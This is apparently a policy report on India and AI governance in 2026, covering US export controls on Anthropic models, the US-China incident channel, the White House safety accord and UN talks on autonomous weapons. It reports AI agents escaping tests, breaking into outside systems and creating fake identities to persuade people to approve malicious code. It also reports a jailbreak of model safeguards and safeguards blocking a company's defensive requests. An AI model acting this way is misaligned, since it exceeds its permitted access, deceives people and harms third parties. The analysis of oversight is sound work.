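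By mid-April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns the payments app Paytm, were pressing Anthropic to let them test their systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) began checking their software for weaknesses that Mythos might expose. Infosys wanted to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to officials cited in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

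MeitY spent nearly two months in talks with the US administration. Fewer than ten of the 150 organisations that Anthropic added to the programme on 2 June were Indian, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which relays a report in the Economic Times. These Indian organisations were in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. The big IT services companies did not get access, although businesses around the world run on code they wrote. The government had also asked for access for CERT-In, its computer emergency team.

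| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect in India |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners | Customers could use Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls on both models | Customers lost Fable 5 |
| 25 June | S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, raised the issue in Washington | He reported an assurance of future access |
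| 26 June | The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations | None |
| 30 June | The US government lifted the controls on both models | None until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | Customers regained Fable 5 |
| 3 July | Krishnan said India was still negotiating for Glasswing access | The government still lacked Mythos 5 |

### Who lost access

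The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

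In practice, Indian customers lost no more than American ones, but only because of how Anthropic ran its service. A company that verified its users' nationality could obey the same order and keep its American customers, so a future ban might affect only foreigners.

The damage in India was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. TCS had announced a day earlier that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude as part of a partnership with Anthropic. Analysts told Business Today (2026) that they expected little effect on current projects, because most were still pilots and the large IT firms used more than one AI supplier.

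These firms face a more serious risk in the longer term. TCS planned to provide Claude to staff in 56 countries and has clients around the world. If governments restrict models by nationality, an American client could keep using a model that the Indian engineers maintaining its systems are barred from using. One analyst thought the prospect of such controls would make companies more cautious about investing in any AI tools.

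Programmers had the most to lose. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that computer and mathematical tasks made up nearly half of Claude's use in India.

### Why the US government acted, and what came back

The ban followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

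If Anthropic is right, the ban did little to stop attackers from using the technique, because they could have used another model. Still, a government that has just learned of a possible vulnerability in a powerful model may prefer to close it before investigating.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Without such a review, the departments that deal with India had no formal occasion to raise how the order would affect the country.

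To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. Fable 5 was therefore slightly worse at coding, the work Indians use Claude for most, when it returned to India. American officials and an American company agreed on this trade-off. It may well have been the right one, but neither had to consider how it would affect programmers in India.

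Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, independent tests of their safeguards and quick notice of serious ways to bypass them. India received no such promises, but they would not necessarily have protected its users from a ban. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model on the same day as everyone else.

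### The assurance Krishnan brought back

Krishnan led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June, while both models were still unavailable. He told ANI that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if India was to build public services on American AI. He also said US officials had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue" (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026).

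Krishnan gave Seth a stronger version the same day, saying American officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance." He also called it "an understanding" and mentioned no document. Neither government has published a written commitment.

A promise not to cut off existing access would have covered Fable 5 in June, but it would give India no claim to a model it has never had. A promise to trusted partners could also cover new models, but the US government would decide who counts as trusted and could change its mind.

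Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who runs Pax Silica, was more guarded in public. In *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), he described the talks as sensitive and "not quite right for public consumption". He promised "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely for the United States and its partners, but did not publicly promise that Washington would never withdraw a model after releasing it.

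No American president could sensibly make that promise without exceptions. If a model turned out to help people attack power grids, the US would be right to cut off access abruptly, for India's sake as well as its own. India's demand for reliable access therefore conflicts with a government's ability to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, which is one of the most useful guardrails it has. A better request would be for vetted defenders such as CERT-In to keep their access when the public loses it, and for the US government to give its reasons within a few days.

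Mythos 5 was the first test of the assurance, and the early results were poor for India. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported on 6 July that the United States had kept its export restrictions on the model and that only the original Glasswing participants could use it. Anthropic, however, says the government had lifted the controls on both models. In both accounts, access for foreign partners still depended on talks with Washington. The Indian organisations joined Glasswing in June, so they would not count among the original participants. The June order did not cover the older Mythos, so they presumably kept access to it.

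### What Pax Silica gives India

The United States started Pax Silica in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that do not depend on China. India joined in February 2026, during the week of the New Delhi summit, as one of roughly the first ten members. The group's declaration is non-binding. Krishnan said members would explore ways to build diversified supply chains for everything AI needs, from electricity and data centres to chips, models and applications.

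The June summit produced two practical projects. *US-India AI Partnership* (2026) reports that the United States committed $50 million to PaxPass, a platform that combines cargo checks with AI-based risk assessment to move trusted goods faster. The other project is the Foundry School, a training scheme run with Stanford University that is meant to supply skilled workers. Krishnan also discussed chip manufacturing and critical minerals with Helberg.

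These are real benefits for a country that wants to make chips but has few of the minerals or machines it needs. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports digital policy researcher Marília Maciel's criticism that membership also ties AI more closely to rival blocs. India's policy of strategic autonomy was meant to avoid that, though India still deals with both sides.

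Membership gave India no formal say over which models Americans could release or who could use them. The June order made no exception for Pax Silica members, and their citizens lost access along with everyone else's. India raised its complaint on the sidelines of the summit, which suggests the subject was not on the main programme. Krishnan told Seth that US officials were considering a review mechanism "internally" before models are released. He reported no offer to include India in it.

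On the five-level scale, India has a seat in Pax Silica but none where American officials decide on release and access. Its Pax Silica seat helped it meet the right people less than two weeks after the ban. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should use Pax Silica as the basis for a transparent framework on access for trusted partners. Outlook India reported that in November India instead signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains.

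### How much India depends on foreign AI

After the ban, MeitY began testing critical government software with other frontier models. According to Gupta, Krishnan said these were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala instead reports the figure as the share of the security testing that existing models could do. Neither version is based on a standard test, and both leave a large gap in the search for the hardest flaws, which defenders most want to find first.

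India has no model of its own near that level. One of its leading developers, Sarvam AI, was raising $300 million in June, half of it from the IT company HCLTech, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, Anthropic was worth $965 billion in August, more than 600 times Sarvam's valuation. Valuations give a fair idea of how much computing power each company can afford, but they are a poor measure of how good its models are.

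The IndiaAI Mission has tried to narrow the gap by subsidising chips. By early 2026 it offered startups and researchers access to more than 38,000 AI processors, mostly from American designers such as Nvidia. Leading American developers have put several times that number into a single cluster.

India's next large public supercomputer depends on Emirati money and American chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agreement with G42, an Emirati state-owned technology group, to build the 8-exaflop machine in India. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) India's contribution is its law, which will govern the machine and require operators to store data within the country.

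Keeping data and servers in India would not have preserved access to the models in June. Anthropic serves Indian customers from capacity it rents in Amazon's Indian data centres, but the US order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

The ban strengthened the position of those who want India to build its own frontier models. PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant* (2026) reported that Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, said the ban reinforced the need for self-reliance. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, had argued against this approach in 2024, saying that India should become the world's "use-case capital" instead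 of building "one more LLM".

Nilekani's position looks weaker after June, but the proposed fund would not end India's dependence on American technology, since much of the money would have to go to American chips. Washington has tried to restrict those too, through a January 2025 Biden administration rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to India and many other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before the caps took effect. Joshi thinks complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", which for India would mean having enough suppliers that no single one can stop its AI work.

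Open-weight models, which Indian companies can run on their own machines, are the quickest way to do that. In July some firms were already considering two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, warned in Gupta's article that the United States might see their widespread adoption as a geopolitical signal.

### Does dependence silence India?

Bindra's warning suggests a pessimistic reading of the episode, in which India needs American models and so will avoid objecting to American rules for fear of losing more access. India's conduct in June partly fits this reading. Krishnan asked for an explanation and for reliable supply, but in his reported remarks he did not challenge Washington's right to issue the order or ask to take part in the next decision. The rest of the conversation took place in private.

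Another explanation for his restraint is that India partly agreed with the Americans. In the month before the ban, India's finance and IT ministers and its central bank had held several meetings on the risks and uses of Mythos. A government worried about attacks on its banks had good reason to want such a model kept away from attackers. Its public complaints were about the abruptness of the cut-off and the reliability of future access.

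India also kept making policy that American companies might dislike. On 3 July, Krishnan said that India was still asking for Glasswing access, and also that the time had probably come for a separate AI law. Announcing a law is easier than enforcing one, and the consultation is now late. But a government frightened of offending Washington would have had an easy excuse to say nothing. The evidence that India was silenced would be much stronger if it had dropped a specific demand after an American threat, but no such case is public.

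India's market gives it some influence over Anthropic, but gave it much less over the Commerce Department, which issued the order. India is the second-largest market for Claude, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February. Anthropic itself had far more revenue at stake than what it earns in India, and it publicly disagreed with the order, but it still had to comply. It later restored Fable 5 for the whole world at once, so nothing suggests that Indian pressure brought the model back.

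India has influence on the US government because Washington fears that India might use other countries' models instead. Thakker (2026), in *Distillation Under TRUST*, argues that Chinese open-weight models are winning the Global South and that this is a problem for both India and the United States. He proposes a joint distillation programme under TRUST, an existing US-India technology initiative. In distillation, developers train a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks the programme would turn a shared weakness into "shared leverage". India would get capable models that are harder to take away, but the United States would have to trust it with some of the abilities Washington had just restricted.

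That bargaining power is limited because India distrusts China more than most countries do, so American officials may doubt that it would let its banks or ministries run on Chinese models. Private companies, however, can switch without anyone's permission. Gupta's sources expected firms that left Anthropic to be slow to return, since they would need to test and certify their systems again. Each abrupt ban therefore reduces the American influence that makes such bans effective.

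The second reading fits the evidence better, if it is not exaggerated. India got a hearing in Washington within two weeks and an oral assurance, which is more than many countries could expect, but it used its influence to ask for access, not for a say in the rules. India could seek both. It could offer to test American models in Indian languages and on its own payment software before their release, and ask in return to be told about serious flaws when the US government is. Washington would get information it cannot easily gather itself, and India would have a reason to be included in discussions that did not depend on goodwill.

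## The US-China talks and the White House accord of September 2026

In the last week of September 2026, the Trump administration agreed with China to continue a dialogue on advanced AI and open an incident channel. It also signed a voluntary AI safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six American companies. India took part in neither negotiation, because the first was between two governments and the second was between a president and the companies that build frontier models or the chips for them.

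### The incidents of the summer

Developers often measure how well a model can hack by giving it a target inside a closed test network. In 2026 several models went beyond such tests and into other people's computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government portal without permission in June, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model, during a British security test, had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Meta also disclosed an incident that month. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign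 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council on 23 September how his company had defended itself. His team first tried closed American models, but safeguards blocked its requests, presumably because defending a network involves asking many of the same questions as attacking one. The team then used an open Chinese model to fight the attack, Roytburg reports. This example was relevant to Indian payment companies, which had spent the spring asking Anthropic for a model to protect their own systems.

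Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

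Both governments at first rejected the idea because each suspected that limits on AI were a trick by the other. President Donald Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. It is surprising, then, that the two governments agreed on anything within weeks. The incidents probably worried their officials more than they said publicly.

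### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping had already met in Beijing in May, where they discussed working together on shared AI safety standards but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The American trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls, one of China's main grievances, had not come up.

US-China talks on AI moved slowly until September. At a G20 finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had only "limited discussions" with the Chinese delegation because Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles the AI talks for Beijing, was absent. IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted guardrails and closer communication, but did not specify what kind of guardrails.

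Bessent and He met in New York shortly before the Washington summit. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first of a new series, as American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, to discuss AI risks.

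On 22 September, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his main meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, speaking beside Trump, Xi said they had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

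The White House published the agreement late on Friday 25 September, after the talks had ended, along with announcements on coal, tariffs and pandas. It was already Saturday in Beijing, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that the Chinese government did not comment immediately. China issued its statement later on the 26th. Journalists who filed stories on Friday afternoon had only the leaders' public remarks to rely on, and could reasonably have concluded that the leaders had agreed nothing new on AI.

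The AI passages in the two governments' statements are three sentences each.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Dialogue | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Agreed, for the same purpose |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
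| Which incidents count | Not stated | Not stated |
| What each side must report, and how soon | Not stated | Not stated |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese continued to write "AI". The difference in terms is trivial, but it shows that the two accounts do not match closely. The next day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The AI passage in the American statement does not mention misuse.

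### What the incident channel can do

The channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese investigators trace the break-in to servers in Virginia. If they have heard nothing from Washington, they may reasonably conclude that the US government ordered it. A prompt warning could stop China from retaliating.

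The governments have not published the rules that would make such a warning likely. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear how serious an incident must be, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's proposal covered incidents related to national security. If that phrase is read narrowly, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing about the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Australian portal, since neither threatened China. A broader reading would have required it to report both, because the same models might have reached a Chinese system next.

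Washington and Beijing have so far published no technical specifications for their AI channel and no rules on which kinds of incident each side must report. Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Washington and Moscow specified the circuits and equipment when they agreed on their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed which kinds of nuclear incident each had to report.

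*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports a separate Chinese announcement that the two militaries are to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. This makes the AI safety channel's scope harder to judge, because officials would have to decide which line to use if an AI system on a military network caused an emergency.

The agreement also does not restrain any developer. Neither government promised to test a model, delay a release or limit training. Analysts cited by CBS News still considered the summit's steps important because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. That seems right for the AI dialogue too, as long as officials use it to settle what they will report. They scheduled the next exchange for November, when Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

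### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Its terms fit on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted for frontier models:

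1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
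4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The clause on hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents, some of which three of the signatories had disclosed.

The accord organises risk controls much like a bank does, but a bank's auditors work under laws that a regulator can enforce. Under the accord, auditors report to the AI company's own board, and the US government imposed no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

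The signatories did not agree on how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, a company can fail to act even when its own people spot a danger. The second and fourth layers are meant to prevent this, but whether they would have done so at OpenAI depends on how independent the board committee is in practice.

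Trump and the companies left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), an Indian account, describes Washington as already considering this. A US law would give the accord the enforcement it lacks, but Congress would decide its terms.

No other government and no Indian or Chinese developer signed the accord. At least four of the six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) had made the Delhi pledges on usage data and multilingual testing seven months earlier. In Washington they accepted internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The summer's incidents and the US government's legal power over companies based in the country explain part of the difference. But Amodei's reaction suggests that at least one company would have accepted more than Trump asked for, and India had not asked for safety commitments.

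### Reactions in India

The most relevant official step in the following weeks was domestic. On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, which MeitY has since delayed. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, lists its planned subjects as safety, a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and the restriction of harm. The promise is hard to read as India's reply to the accord, because MeitY was already planning a law.

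Industry was quicker to respond. Within a week, experts told the Press Trust of India that India should write its own safety framework and not copy Trump's, as Business Standard reported in *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat said that Indian companies mostly build applications, not large models. He wanted an Indian commitment to ensure that AI works reliably in local languages and does not take advantage of people who know little about it. Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the developer Gnani.ai, wanted foreign frontier models to face the same rules as Indian ones. His company competes with the foreign developers, so he has a commercial interest in this, but the point is fair because a pact that only Indian companies signed would leave out the models most likely to cause serious harm.

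Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought India could take inspiration from the American accord. He called for testing before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems, and specific people to be made responsible for AI risks. The companies in Washington had already accepted audits, but reporting serious problems would go further if the reports went to somebody outside the company. Mandal's version would therefore be more a stricter accord than a distinctively Indian one.

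The experts disagreed about whether voluntary promises would be enough. Srikanth Velamakanni, chairman of the industry association Nasscom, called them "necessary but woefully insufficient". He wanted binding rules, including on transparency, and cited medicines and aviation as industries where competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. Others trusted self-regulation more, and many favoured a mix of voluntary and binding measures, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026).

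Velamakanni's position carries some weight because industry associations usually resist binding rules, and Nasscom reportedly sits on the committee that advises the government on AI. He also linked domestic rules to diplomacy, arguing that an Indian commitment could be a "building block" towards a global understanding. He said India could use its place in the Global Partnership on AI and its record as summit host to help prevent the worst outcomes without letting others deny frontier models to the Global South. His concern with access is close to the Indian government's, but he raised catastrophic risk alongside it and said safety must "stay ahead of capability".

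Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, went further on 14 October and called for a global framework like the one for aviation. He said it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026). Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane can take part. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to follow the inquiry. Under a similar system for AI, India would have a right to information even if it never built a frontier model.

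Some analysts were more sceptical, telling CNA that India was not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern than a slowdown (CNA, 2026, *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*). But wider adoption would also increase the number of Indian systems that an escaped agent could reach. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), published the same day, warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for developing countries and India "will inherit their answers".

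### Should two countries settle this between themselves?

Bessent justified two-party talks by saying that the United States and China are the leading AI powers "by a lot". An agreement between them covers nearly all the companies whose models could cause this kind of incident, and adding India would not bring in another frontier developer. Two governments also have fewer positions to reconcile. Bessent and He announced an agreement less than four weeks after a missed meeting in Asheville, while the UN's Global Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027 and cannot adopt rules. A government whose company has lost control of a model will also find it easier to admit this to one counterpart in private than to 193 states.

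The argument from speed is weaker than it sounds. The same two leaders discussed AI safety in May and signed nothing, and their September accord was easy to accept because it postponed the difficult questions.

The main objection is that third countries bear the effects, and the summer's incidents support it. The portal that OpenAI's agent entered belonged to Australia. Australia would not have learned anything through a US-China channel, and neither would India if the next portal were Indian. As a US treaty ally, Australia at least has long-established ways of getting information from Washington, while India has fewer.

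Two days before the White House published the agreement, Amodei proposed a wider system to the Security Council. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared incident reporting. A wider system has drawbacks for India because, as Roytburg observes, a few rich companies could meet its testing and verification demands most easily. But it would give India a right to hear about incidents, which the bilateral channel does not.

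The two-party format can be defended as a way to begin, but it does not justify failing to tell a victim country that an AI agent has entered its systems. Washington and Beijing could promise to warn any such country and still negotiate alone. This would require little of them and would not slow their talks.

### A role or a briefing for India

A seat at the talks was never available to India, so the most it could realistically request was a briefing. Bessent spoke to other G20 governments at Asheville. They were "always very interested in what we were doing", he said, and he offered to show them how the United States had organised industry working groups to make its financial system more resilient. India belongs to the G20, though IANS does not name the governments concerned. The offer was useful for a country worried about its banks, but it covered preparation for AI rather than the negotiations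 with China. The AI passages that the United States and China published in September do not provide for briefing other governments.

A request for a briefing would normally go through embassies, so the lack of a public request would not prove that India never made one. India had the opportunity to ask, since Xi attended the BRICS summit in New Delhi ten days before he arrived in Washington, and Indian officials had been talking to the Americans about AI access since the June export controls. India's policy of dealing with both powers is an advantage because it can make the same request to each.

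India also has reason to ask whether the dialogue covers open-weight models. At Asheville, Bessent said the two countries needed to keep powerful language models away from "non-state actors". Taken literally, that would rule out releasing the most capable models as open weights. Indian companies were considering Chinese open models as a fallback after losing access to American ones in June. If Washington persuaded Beijing to restrict such releases, India could lose that fallback through an agreement it had no part in. Neither government has announced such a plan, and China has so far promoted open models. Still, India would be better placed to object before an agreement than after one.

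Trump and Xi planned two more meetings for the end of the year, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November and the G20 summit in Florida in December. India is not a member of APEC, so it had no place at the Shenzhen summit. It is a member of the G20, so Prime Minister Narendra Modi could speak to both presidents directly in Florida.

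## Autonomous weapons and military AI

India helped adopt a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva three weeks before the US-China talks of September 2026 ended. It had no part in those talks, but under the CCW's consensus rule it could have blocked the Geneva text on its own. It had little reason to, because the United States and Russia had already removed several of the strictest provisions.

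### How the CCW expert group works

The CCW's limits on weapons are all in its five protocols, which governments join separately. They cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. India belongs to all five, as it confirmed in its 2024 statement to the annual meeting. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol to cover them.

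Most of the work takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties set up in 2016 after three years of informal talks. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, according to IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law on how armies may fight) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

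In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft the contents of an agreement but not decide whether it would be a treaty. It met for ten days a year. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations commented. The Red Cross and campaign groups could also comment, but only the parties could adopt the result.

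The consensus rule gives each government power over procedure as well as wording. When the last session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia accepted the arrangements for outside groups on condition that none of them accused a state of anything, and warned that its consent would lapse if one did. This is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. In den Bosch had 30 hours of meeting time left, so a long argument about procedure could have prevented agreement on the whole text.

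### What the draft text proposes

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW has 128 members, so the figure shows only that none of them objected.

In den Bosch summarised the text the following week at a preparatory meeting, of which the UN also published an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He described five main parts:

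- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, broad enough to survive changes in technology;
- a statement of how international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with an explanation of how armed forces exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that its users can understand its likely effects;
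- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The text is not yet binding, but the French delegate said it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The text lost several safeguards on the last day. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors. They removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and another that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. They also deleted a provision on ethical considerations. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent.

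Austria's delegate gave a similar account at the preparatory meeting, complaining of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by "a few delegations". The American delegate said instead that the group had run out of time on some questions, such as when a government should review a weapon after modifying it. This matters for AI because a software update can change how a weapon chooses targets after it has passed legal review.

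### India's preferred forum and instrument

In October 2022 India told the General Assembly that talks on autonomous weapons were "most appropriately continued" in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its ambassador in Geneva, Anupam Ray, repeated the point on 26 August 2024 and said that India could support "a politically binding instrument" based on the CCW's eleven guiding principles (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024). Governments would publicly promise to follow such an instrument, but breaking that promise would not violate a treaty.

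India's main argument for the CCW is that it includes the major military powers. This is reasonable, since rules without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the armies most likely to use these weapons. India also has a veto in the CCW, which it lacks in the General Assembly, though its diplomats do not emphasise this advantage.

Ray added that emerging technologies could improve compliance with the laws of war, and that governments should not stigmatise them, because they can also reduce poverty. India repeated the warning about stigma in March 2025 and in February and September 2026. The software that guides a weapon may be similar to the software that guides a delivery drone, but a binding rule against one use of a technology need not hold back the technology itself. The CCW's fourth protocol, which India accepted, bans laser weapons designed to blind people, and surgeons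 and surveyors still use lasers without stigma.

### Which weapons India would cover

India set out its definition of lethal autonomous weapons at the expert group's session of 3–7 March 2025. Under the definition in India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), the weapon must be lethal in both design and use, and it must identify, select and engage its target without human involvement in any of those steps. India excluded drones and remotely piloted vehicles that have only some autonomy.

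The second test is very demanding. A drone might search an area, pick out a lorry and dive at it while an operator watches a screen and can call off the attack. That operator is "on the loop", in military terms, so the drone would fall outside the new rules under India's definition, even if the operator were watching forty drones at once and had two seconds to react.

India supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. That law already forbids the use of any weapon that cannot comply with it, so the ban would add clarity but few new limits. India also accepted "prescribed controls and regulations" on the use of weapons with less autonomy.

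Its detailed amendments would have made those controls looser.

| Subject of the draft, March 2025 | India's request | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Delete it throughout, and keep "human judgement" | Armed forces could rely more on decisions they made before an attack |
| "Civilians" and "civilian objects" | Write "non-combatants" and "non-military objectives" | Less settled terms would replace the standard legal ones |
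| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | Add "where appropriate and feasible" | Each government would have more room to decide when they apply |
| Measures to reduce risk | Write that states "are encouraged to" take them, instead of "should" | A weaker recommendation |
| Whether new rules cover development | Limit them to use | Laboratories could develop any system |

India's reason for dropping "civilians" was that civilians sometimes take part in fighting. Existing law covers this, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A vaguer term could endanger people who have taken no part in the fighting.

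India had a better case on research. It argued that humanitarian law regulates how armies fight, and that hard-to-meet duties at the design stage would hold back innovation. But soldiers cannot fix an unpredictable targeting system in the field, so some decisions about safe use must be made before deployment. India partly accepted this when it supported "rigorous testing and evaluation" before weapons are deployed.

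### The dispute over "context-appropriate human judgement and control"

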